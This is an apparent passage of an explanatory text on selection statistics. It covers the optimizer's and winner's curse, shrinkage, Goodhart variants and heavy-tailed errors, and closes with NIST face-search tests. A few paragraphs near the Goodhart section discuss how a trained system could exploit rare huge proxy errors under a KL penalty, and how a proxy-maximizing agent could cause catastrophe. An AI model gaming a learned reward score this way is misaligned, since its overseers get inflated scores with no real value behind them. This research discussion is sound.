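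Balding and Donnelly's two trials also assume that the witness and the DNA test err independently. This is plausible because the DNA markers have no known connection with appearance. But face recognition selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness is likely to make some of the same errors, as the students did in the lineup experiment.

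## Why the highest score is usually too high: the optimizer's curse

A DNA match is either right or wrong, but many scores estimate an amount, such as the profit from an investment or the benefit of a medical treatment. People who always choose the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than they expected, even when the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

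Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors lie between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the highest will, on average, expect 0.85 and get zero. They call this average gap the expected disappointment.

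Here, "true value" means the value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. A company might pay $50,000 for a study of its options when a complete analysis would cost millions, so it has to accept some error in its estimates.

### Why the winning estimate is biased

Every option is equally likely to be overrated or underrated, but the overrated ones are more likely to rank first. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this biases the top score upward. The proof compares the chosen option with the one that has the highest true value, which may be the same option.

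1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have come first.
2. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because every estimate is unbiased and the estimates played no part in making that option the best.
3. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's.

The chosen option's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed, equally large or independent of one another.

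The size of the bias depends on whether the errors are independent. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $1 million. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the winning estimate is $500,000 too high on average. If the estimates share their whole error, perhaps because both rely on the same figure for the oil in a field, the winning estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the bias disappears. The shared error shifts both estimates equally, so it gives neither option an advantage.

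### What happens as the search grows

About one in 740 normally distributed errors exceeds 3 standard deviations, but among 1,000 independent errors there is a 74% chance that at least one does. The calculation is the same as for a false match in a large gallery. The table shows how the averages grow. In its last two columns, the candidates' true values also vary and are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

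| Number of candidates | Highest error (the top score if all true values are zero) | Top score if true values vary | True value of that top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

For large N, the highest error is roughly √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives 5.3 for a million candidates, which is slightly too high. The highest error grows slowly, rising only from 3.2 for a thousand candidates to 4.9 for a million.

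When true values vary too, the variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, and their standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.41. The top score among 1,000 candidates therefore averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so half of that 4.6 is error.

If every candidate has the same true value, a larger search only increases the amount by which the top score exaggerates that value. If true values vary as in the table, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the exaggeration from 2.3 to 3.4, but it also raises the top scorer's true value by the same amount. The larger search is worthwhile if that gain justifies the resources needed to score the extra candidates.

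### Oil leases and the winner's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a closely related effect in 1971. They argued that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases because the winner of an auction tends to be a company that has overestimated the tract's value. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, their paper was the first to use the term "winner's curse". A mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported their claim and extended it to more general conditions.

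In an auction, several bidders estimate the value of one thing. If ten companies value the same tract with independent errors whose standard deviation is $10 million, the highest valuation is about $15 million too high on average. The same arithmetic produces the optimizer's curse when one person estimates the values of several things.

Thaler (1988) suggests that teachers auction a jar of coins to their students. He expects the average bid to be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but the winner to pay more than they are worth. EconPort, an economics teaching site, advises bidders to assume that their own estimate is the highest and to lower it before they bid.

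In 1984, Harrison and March wrote more generally about disappointment after decisions, and Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from them. The statistician Andrew Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently published a similar analysis in 2007. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman recalls that other researchers had cited the 2007 paper only three times.

### Exaggeration and wrong choices

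Gelman stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. In the search of 1,000 candidates, the best candidate's true value averages 3.2 and the top scorer's averages 2.3, so the top scorer usually isn't the best candidate. It is still the best choice when the true values are unknown, because a higher score means a higher expected true value. The runner-up's score averages about 4.2, which corresponds to an expected true value of only 2.1.

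Smith and Winkler also examined three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart, with the same estimation errors as before. The figures they published for disappointment were wrong, and in 2007 they issued a correction, attributing the mistake to an error in their simulation.

| Gap between neighboring options | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
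|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Disappointment is greatest when the gap is zero, but then the options are equally good, so no choice can be wrong. As the gap widens, the best option is chosen more often and disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than the original figures suggested.

The original figures match the result of subtracting the best option's true value from the winning estimate, instead of the chosen option's true value. With a gap of 1, the winning estimate averages about 1.22. Subtracting the best option's value of 1 leaves 0.22, the figure first published. But the chosen option is worth only about 0.68 on average, because it is sometimes one of the worse two, and subtracting that leaves 0.54. The decision maker loses the difference, an average of 0.32, by sometimes choosing a worse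 option.

Exaggerated scores can also cause a wrong choice when the winner of a search is compared with an option from outside the search. Suppose an organization already has an option known to be worth 3. The top scorer among 1,000 new candidates scores 4.6 and looks better, but it is worth only 2.3 on average.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior, which describes how true values are distributed before anyone sees the scores. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If true values and errors are both normal, Bayes' rule gives:

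expected true value = prior mean + reliability × (score − prior mean)

reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score toward the prior mean. In the search of 1,000 candidates, the prior mean is zero and the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half, so a score of 4.6 becomes 2.3. For the three options worth nothing, the variance of true values is zero, so the reliability is zero and every score shrinks to zero, their true value.

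The formula does not include the number of candidates. A score of 4.6 implies a true value of 2.3 whether it is the highest of 1,000 scores or the only one measured. A larger search only makes such a score more likely. For the same reason, choosing the candidate with the highest shrunken score adds no new bias, as long as the prior and the error model are right.

When all candidates share the same prior and their scores are equally reliable, shrinkage doesn't change their order. The chooser still picks the same candidate, but with a corrected estimate of its value.

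### When some scores are less reliable

The order can change if some measurements are noisier than others. The blog post *How much do you believe your results* describes a hypothetical government program that tests 2,000 health treatments whose true benefits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the trials are precise, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3. The averages below follow from these assumptions.

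| | 1,000 precise trials | 1,000 noisy trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 50% | 10% |
| Top score | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| True benefit of the top scorer | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| True benefit of the ten highest scorers | 1.9 | 0.8 |

If the program ranks all 2,000 treatments by raw score, those from noisy trials will almost certainly fill the top ten places, and the program will promote treatments with an average benefit of 0.8 instead of 1.9. Ranking by shrunken score avoids this mistake. Almost no treatments from the noisy trials would then make the top ten, so the program could have skipped those trials.

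The top scorer from a group of noisy trials can have a lower expected benefit than the top scorer from a group of precise ones, even when the treatments in the noisy trials are better on average. If those treatments had a mean benefit of 1 instead of zero, their top score would average 11.3. Shrinking it toward the new mean gives 1 + 0.1 × 10.3, or about 2.0, which is still below the 2.3 expected for the top scorer in the precise trials.

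A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by random amounts of up to 19 coins either way. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest was 60. Anyone who chose that box would have received 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than expected and five fewer than the correctly labeled box holds.

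### When nobody knows which scores are unreliable

Suppose the health program no longer knows which of its trials are noisy, and the errors in the noisy half have a standard deviation of 10. A very high score is then evidence that the trial was noisy and the score is unreliable, because a precise trial almost never produces such a high score.

| Score | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected true benefit |
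|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.43 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.09 |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.10 |
| 30 | almost 0% | 0.30 |

The top score will average about 33, and a treatment with that score has an expected benefit of only 0.3. A treatment that scores 2.5 is a much better choice.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, reached a similar conclusion about people and companies. In one of their models, each early success makes later ones more likely. Very able people are rare and moderately able people are common, so the moderately able people whose early luck builds into extreme success can outnumber the very able at the top. The people with the highest expected ability are then those who did well, but not extremely well. Their second model replaces this feedback with random noise and gives similar results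 when the noise is large.

Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that this happens when people differ little in merit but greatly in how much one success makes the next more likely. An extreme result then mostly indicates strong feedback, just as an extreme score in the table mostly indicates a noisy trial. They also describe an earlier model by James March, in which companies differ in how variable their performance is. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is more likely to be the most variable one, whatever its average performance. The same effect may apply to forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a rare big hit can be a sign of poor judgment.

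The evidence from real careers is mixed. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single. This fits the theory, but the rank of a next single is a measure of success and only an indirect sign of talent.

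According to the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a Swedish study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared men's scores on a military aptitude test with their earnings around age 40. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor (€60,000) a year, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The study covered only men and only one kind of ability. It gives good evidence that the highest earners are no more able than people who earn somewhat less, and weaker evidence that they are less able.

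### Where the remedy can fail

Shrinkage requires a prior and an error model, and Ben-Haim objects that decision makers may have no way of knowing either. Sometimes both can be estimated from the scores. If the scores have a variance of 2 and repeated measurements show that the errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. But this estimate depends mostly on ordinary candidates, so the shrinkage formula may not work for the highest scorer, where the analyst needs it.

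Underestimating the errors in the scores can leave much of the exaggeration in place. If the health program wrongly treats its original noisy trials as precise, it shrinks their top score from 10.3 to only about 5.1, while the true benefit averages 1.0.

How much to lower a high score also depends on the shape of the prior. In a comment on *How much do you believe your results*, a reader reports that a Cauchy distribution fits more than 20,000 treatment effects from Cochrane, a collection of reviews of medical trials. A Cauchy distribution has far more extreme values than a normal one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 implies a true value of 5 under the normal prior used above and about 9.8 under a standard Cauchy prior.

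A score of 10 would be so unlikely under the normal prior that an analyst who saw one should suspect that an assumption is wrong. The analyst can't tell from the score alone whether the candidate's true value or its error is extreme. If extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the analyst should hardly believe the score.

Measuring the top candidates again avoids the need for a prior. In the search of 1,000 candidates, the top scorer averages 4.6 the first time and 2.3 on an independent second measurement, because its lucky error does not carry over. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection is Worse* how much depends on that independence. They simulated 50 companies whose performance was the sum of skill and luck, replacing the worst 10% with new companies each round. When luck changed each round, the share of highly skilled companies kept rising. When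 each company kept the same luck for life and extreme luck was fairly common, the share rose at first, then fell almost to its starting level of 50%. An artifact measured again by the same method is like a company with lifelong luck, because the same flaw will raise its score both times.

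## When errors take over the top of the list: tails and extremal Goodhart

When all the scores are equally reliable, the optimizer's curse exaggerates the top score but doesn't change the ranking. Artifacts can make the ranking wrong, because beyond some point a higher score may make a candidate less likely to be a target. Whether this happens depends on how often targets and non-targets reach each score.

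### The odds of a target at each score

Bayes' rule in its odds form works for a single score as well as for an alert. The likelihood ratio then compares how common scores close to *s* are among targets and among non-targets. Statisticians measure this with the density, the height of a distribution's curve at *s*:

odds of a target at score *s* = (targets ÷ non-targets) × (density of target scores at *s* ÷ density of non-target scores at *s*)

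The base-rate odds are the same for every candidate, so only the density ratio can make one candidate more likely than another to be a target. If the ratio keeps rising with the score, the top scorer is always the best candidate to check, but the ratio can level off or fall. In the table, target scores center on 5 and non-target scores on 0.

| How the scores spread | Ratio at 6 | Ratio at 8 | Ratio at 10 |
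|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, standard deviation 1 | 40 million | 880 billion | 19 quadrillion |
| Both thin out exponentially, at the same rate | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| Both normal, but non-targets have a standard deviation of 2 | 109 | 66 | 2 |

In the first row, each extra point of score multiplies the odds of a target by 148. In the second, each extra point makes targets and non-targets rarer by the same factor, so a score of 10 is no stronger evidence than a score of 6. If one candidate in 100,000 is a target, the odds never get better than about 1 to 670, however high the score. In the third row, the ratio peaks near 6.7 and then falls, because the non-targets vary more and so produce most of the extreme scores.

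### A search that reaches artifacts

A few artifacts are enough to make the ratio fall, even if non-targets as a group don't vary more. Examples include molecules that score well because of flaws in the programs chemists use to search for drugs.

An invented population has three kinds of members. Nearly all are ordinary non-targets, whose scores average 0. One in 100,000 is a target, and targets' scores average 5. One in a million is an artifact, and artifacts' scores average 8. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

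| Score | Chance that the candidate is a target |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.6% |

The chance that a candidate is a target peaks at 98% near a score of 5.8. Below that, a higher score mainly rules out ordinary non-targets. Above it, almost all the candidates are targets or artifacts, and each extra point multiplies the odds of an artifact over a target by about 20. At a score of 8, the odds are about nine to one against a target, though they would be almost nine million to one in favor if there were no artifacts.

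A small search seldom gets that far. If 100,000 candidates include exactly one target, it ranks first about two times in three. An ordinary candidate beats it a quarter of the time, and an artifact less than a tenth of the time. (Random batches of 100,000 contain no target 37% of the time. Over all random batches, the top candidate is a target 47% of the time.)

The next table shows the average makeup of the ten highest scorers in searches of different sizes. The counts include everyone above the score that ten candidates are expected to exceed.

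| Candidates searched | Ordinary non-targets in the top ten | Targets | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 2.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 100 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Increasing the population from 100,000 candidates to a million greatly improves the top ten, because the best of ten targets outscore most of the ordinary candidates. Increasing it to ten million makes the top ten worse, because the population then contains about ten artifacts, nearly enough to fill the list.

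The targets haven't disappeared from the larger search. They are just below the artifacts:

| Part of the list, from 10 million candidates | Ordinary non-targets | Targets | Artifacts | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18% |
| Top 50 | 1 | 39 | 10 | 79% |
| Top 100 | 24 | 66 | 10 | 66% |
| Top 1,000 | 901 | 89 | 10 | 9% |

A laboratory that can test only ten candidates should therefore prefer the search of one million. A laboratory that can test 100 should prefer the search of ten million, because its top 100 candidates include about 66 targets, while the smaller search contains only ten in total. If the laboratory can choose only one candidate from the larger search, picking at random from the top 100 finds a target about two-thirds of the time, while picking the top scorer finds one less than 1% of the time. Quantilizers, a proposed type of software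 agent, choose actions in a similar way.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands on Garrabrant's 2017 list and distinguishes four ways this happens. Two, causal and adversarial Goodhart, involve someone who intervenes in the system or has goals of their own. The other two arise from selection alone.

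Regressional Goodhart covers effects like the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores so extreme that the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk. His height was caused by a pituitary gland disorder that ordinary tall people don't have.

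Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal Goodhart. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the relationship is the same everywhere but people have learned a simplified version of it. Suppose the benefit of a drug is *x* − 0.1*x*², where *x* is the dose. Up to a dose of 1, the simpler rule "benefit equals dose" is never off by more than 0.1. Someone who uses the rule to choose among doses up to 10 will pick 10 and expect a benefit of 10, but the true benefit at that dose is zero, and the best dose is 5.

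The second route is a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different at the extremes. Their example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the link between measured wind speed and damage changes at that point. The invented search has this kind of change near a score of 5.8, where artifacts begin to displace targets.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the original list, objects that the regressional kind doesn't resemble what Goodhart's law first described, and that including it requires a very broad definition. This is a reasonable complaint about the name, but regressional and extremal Goodhart still need separate names because the first calls for a searcher to lower the estimate and keep the top candidate, while the second calls for picking a different candidate.

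### How the tails of value and error compete

Even without a separate class of artifacts, candidates with large errors can fill the top of a list if very large errors are common enough. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. A high score can come from a high value, a large error or some of each, and the most likely combination depends on how quickly values and errors become rarer as they get larger.

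If value and error are both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6. A high score is then good evidence of a high value. But if value is still normal and the density of large errors falls only with the fourth power of their size, an error of 6 is a sixteenth as common as an error of 3. The score is then between five and six times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 6 as from a value of 3 and an error of 3.

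A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, as in the second case, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when a searcher keeps raising the threshold and accepts any candidate above it.

- If the error is independent of the value and its tail is light enough, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit. "Light enough" means that errors above *t* + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above *t*, and the values themselves must have no upper limit.
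- If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the tail of the values is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of the whole population. In the limit, the searcher does no better than someone who picks at random.

Exponential errors fall between these conditions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed the case where errors are exponential and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the selection threshold rises, the average value of the selected candidates increases at first and then stays constant.

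How well extreme scores indicate value depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also considered values and errors that both follow power laws, in which density falls with a fixed power of size. When the values have the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide at the extremes, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme value. So a search for rare successes of enormous value can tolerate errors that would ruin a search among candidates of similar value.

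Heavy-tailed errors matter more as a search grows. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models authors who try many small changes to a paper and keep the one that raises its score most. It gives a formula for the highest of many draws from a Pareto distribution, a common heavy-tailed distribution. If the chance of exceeding *x* is 1 ÷ *x*³, the median highest value is about 11 among a thousand draws and 113 among a million. With errors like these, a search a thousand times larger makes the largest error ten times as large, while the best normally distributed true value increases by only about half.

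### A simulation of best-of-*n*

The theorems describe a limit that no finite search reaches, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-*n*, which means drawing *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. They increased *n* from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and most kinds of error had a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and value was 0.89 over the whole population.

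With normal errors, the winner's true value rose throughout. They also tried two heavy-tailed versions of the bell curve (Student's *t* distributions) and a lognormal error, each with two distributions of true values. In five of these six combinations, the winner's true value rose at first and began to fall once *n* reached roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, they reported a peak at around 100,000 draws, but the simulation ended at about that point, so it offers little support for the later decline they report. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the winner's true value.

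The simulation shows that we can't tell from a correlation of 0.89 whether best-of-1,000 will beat best-of-100. Even with heavy-tailed errors, moderate selection helped in most of these combinations, and only stronger selection lost the gains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related theorem about agents. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed proxy causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. If they limit the agent's capabilities enough, though, the proxy can still bring improvements.

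Penalizing unusual choices doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of a system's choices depart from a starting pattern. Developers use such penalties when they train language models against a learned score. If errors are heavy-tailed, the system can choose, one time in a million, an option whose score is a million points too high. This raises its average score by about one point with almost no penalty and adds nothing to the true value. The theorem shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't establish whether training would find it.

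### How closely a score must track the truth

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule for how strictly one can safely select. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. If errors follow a power law, they suggest that selecting a share of candidates smaller than ε can be counterproductive. When error and value are independent, ε follows from the correlation ρ between score and value:

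ε = √(1 ÷ ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the rule limits a searcher to selecting the top 48% or more. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Few scores come close to meeting this requirement, but it assumes independent errors, a power-law tail and true values with an upper limit. Even where these assumptions hold, the rule is far too strict. The next table uses their model with a correlation of 0.99, true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the power-law exponent of 3.5 from their plots. The averages come from a direct calculation.

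| Share selected | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 14% | 0.93 |
| Top 5% | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.83 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.67 |

In this model, overselection loses much of the benefit for someone who takes only the top one in 10,000. But the rule also forbids taking the top 1%, even though that group is slightly better on average than the top 14%, which the rule allows.

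With normal errors, stricter selection raises the average true value of the selected group without limit. At a correlation of 0.9 between score and true value, the true values of the top 1% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for a perfect score. The correlation within the selected group shrinks toward zero because the selected scores lie close together. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the point where optimization becomes useless, which is wrong in the normal case because the average true value is still rising.

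### When the error depends on the value

If errors are independent of values, even extreme selection does at least as well on average as a random pick. A candidate with a higher true value needs less luck to pass any threshold, so passing is never evidence of a lower value. A search can do worse than chance only if the largest errors tend to occur with the worst candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that value and error are independent. They first let the two be jointly normal, with a single correlation between them. As long as the true values vary more than the errors, stricter selection keeps raising the true value. They call this "benign" because the goal still improves, even though the score becomes less informative within the selected group.

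Suppose errors have half the standard deviation of the true values. At high thresholds, raising the threshold by one point then raises the average true value of the selected candidates by 0.8 points if error and value are independent, by 0.71 points if their correlation is 0.5, and by a full point if it is −0.5. A negative correlation helps because the score understates the value of the best candidates.

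The condition that values vary more than errors is essential. If errors have twice the standard deviation of the values and a correlation of −0.75 with them, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. But in a jointly normal population this reversal holds at every score, so a modest random sample would reveal it. Scores are dangerous when they work well over the ordinary range and fail only at the top.

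Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a heavy-tailed example in which the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. True values average 1 and cannot fall below zero. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected candidates falls toward zero. They add that it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, but a lighter tail also makes high scores rarer, so the same high threshold selects a smaller share of candidates. When the searcher selects a fixed share instead, their formulas imply about the same average value for lighter and heavier tails. For the top one in 10,000 candidates, it is about 0.0001.

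El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that selection can be infinitely harmful even if the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value. This happens if the error's tail is heaviest among the worst candidates.

Selecting the highest scores can also fail when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for candidates whose value is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for those inside it. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from a candidate inside that range with a lucky error than from one whose value exceeds 6. They say that the average value of the selected candidates tends to zero as the threshold rises. Working through the example gives a limit of 1, but their main point still holds, because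 the average value stops growing even though every error is light-tailed and unbiased.

All these examples are constructed. They prove that dependence can make a score fail even when it passes the usual checks, but they cannot show how common such dependence is.

### Are the top candidates disproportionately errors?

The rarity of targets alone can fill most of the top of a list with errors. In the invented search of 100,000, nine of the top ten are ordinary non-targets. But a candidate's chance of being a target still rises with its score over most of the range this search reaches, so the first candidate is usually the best one to check.

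For the very top to be worse than the ranks just below it, two conditions must hold:

1. Beyond some score, the density of target scores falls faster than the density of non-target scores, so the density ratio declines.
2. The search is large enough to produce candidates well beyond that score.

In the invented population, the ratio starts to fall at a score of 5.8, and a search needs about 320,000 candidates for the expected number above that score to reach one. For scores that estimate an amount, the corresponding first condition is that the expected true value falls as the score rises.

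The claim fails when the ratio rises throughout, as it does with two normally distributed groups with the same spread. It also fails when artifacts typically score lower than targets. If the artifacts' scores centered on 4 instead of 8, the searcher would waste some effort on them in the middle of the list, but the very top would still be mostly targets, even if artifacts were more common overall.

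If artifacts typically score higher than targets, making them rarer only postpones the problem. Suppose engineers eliminate 99% of artifacts. The score at which a candidate is equally likely to be a target or an artifact then rises from 7.3 to 8.8. A search of ten million candidates would usually contain no artifacts, and its top ten would be almost entirely targets. But a search of a billion would again contain about ten artifacts, and they would usually take the first few places.

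### Why validation samples miss the artifacts

Suppose a developer tests the score on 1,000 known targets and 10,000 randomly chosen non-targets. The targets' scores center on 5 and the non-targets' on 0, and the highest non-target scores about 3.9. The developer concludes that an item scoring 8 is almost certainly a target, but in the full population the chance is 10%.

The test contains no mistake in the ordinary sense, but its 10,000 non-targets have a 99% chance of including no artifacts. The developer would need about three million non-targets for a 95% chance of including at least one. Seeing no artifacts among 10,000 is compatible with a rate as high as three in 10,000, which is 300 times the actual rate and would be disastrous in a large search.

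The usual summary statistics describe typical candidates, so they don't help detect errors at the top of the list. Ten artifacts among ten million candidates barely change the average error, yet they take about eight of the top ten places. Estimating the tail from the sample is also unreliable, because artifacts arise from a flaw that the sampled candidates may not share.

A successful pilot search is only limited evidence that the full search will work. Nine out of ten pilots with 100,000 candidates would contain no artifact, so a developer could get good results from several and still be unprepared for a search of ten million. The most informative candidates to check are the highest scorers from the full search. Testing the top ten would reveal the problem, and comparing them with candidates ranked 11 to 100, about 72% of whom are targets, would show that the score becomes misleading only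 at the very top.

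## Laboratory tests of face search in galleries of millions

A test on a few thousand faces can easily miss the false matches that rank highest in a search of millions. NIST's tests come closer to a full search because they use galleries of up to 12 million people.

Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. The main collection consists of mugshots US police took between 2002 and 2017. When police photographed someone more than once, NIST can use the newest picture as the probe and put an older one in the gallery.

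*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes mugshot galleries of 640,000, 1.6 million, 3 million, 6 million and 12 million people. The probes are the same for every gallery, so any change in the results comes from the gallery. The miss rate is calculated from 154,549 probes of people who are in the gallery, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from another 331,254 probes of people who are not. Many academic tests leave out people who are not in the gallery and count only how often the right person ranks first, so a weak match counts as much as a strong one.

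NIST also measures selectivity, the average number of false matches per search for someone who is not in the gallery. A selectivity of 0.01 could mean that one search in 100 returns one stranger, or that one in 1,000 returns ten. The FPIR is ten times higher in the first case, but reviewers have the same number of faces to check.

### How misses change as the gallery grows

Enlarging the gallery hardly affects whether the right person appears on a candidate list. In NIST's tests of 2018 software, a Microsoft algorithm left the right person out of the top 50 in 0.04% of searches of 640,000 people and 0.06% of searches of 12 million. For an NEC algorithm, the rate rose from 0.08% to 0.09%.

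Enlarging a gallery lowers the right person's rank only when the added strangers outscore them. If only one stranger in ten billion would outscore the true match, the chance that anyone does in a gallery of 12 million strangers is about 0.1%. If one in ten million would, the chance is 70%. Larger galleries therefore mainly harm searches whose true match already had a weak score, often because of a poor picture or a long gap between the two photographs.

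Some of the misses came from faults in the test data. In a gallery of 12 million people with one photograph each, the Microsoft algorithm's top-50 miss rate fell from 0.21% to 0.09% when NIST excluded profile views, pictures without a face and clerical errors. Real databases contain such pictures too, so Grother and colleagues advise increasing the published miss rates to allow for them.

Requiring matches to score above a threshold makes misses far more common. Grother and colleagues found that, in the largest gallery, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches. When they set the threshold for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of one in 1,000, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people in the gallery, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. Even the two best missed many more people once the threshold allowed fewer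 than about one false positive in 400 searches. At that point the weakest true matches, from old or poor photographs, score no higher than the strongest false ones.

At a looser false positive identification rate of one in 100, enlarging the gallery to 12 million reduced every algorithm's accuracy much less than up to 18 years of aging did.

Software has improved since then. Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows that current algorithms rank the portrait first, with a high score, even when the probe is a full profile view or a picture taken 17 years later. With one other photograph of him, however, the portrait ranked outside the top 50, and with another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15.

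According to Grother, a search always succeeds if the software is recent and among the best, the target is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the probe is unaltered and reasonably clear. One man's photographs can't establish a success rate of 100%, but these conditions are a useful guide to when a laboratory result applies.

Face search often misses people who were young in their gallery photographs and have aged since. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs were taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. Grother notes that some other algorithms do much better.

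Published rankings also need care because they depend on the threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reports that NIST's comparison table sets the FPIR at three in 1,000. The same software would miss more matches at one in 1,000. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reports that NIST suspended its face tests in August 2025 to install new datasets. Scores from before and after the suspension may therefore not be comparable.

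### Why some algorithms escape the growth formula

If software compares the probe with each face separately and the threshold stays fixed, enlarging the gallery from 640,000 faces to 12 million should produce almost 19 times as many false matches. An FPIR of one in 1,000 would become about one in 53. NIST cites a SenseTime algorithm whose measured FPIR rises in line with gallery size and an NEC algorithm whose FPIR does not. Some algorithms keep the FPIR constant by preventing the highest non-match scores from rising as the gallery grows.

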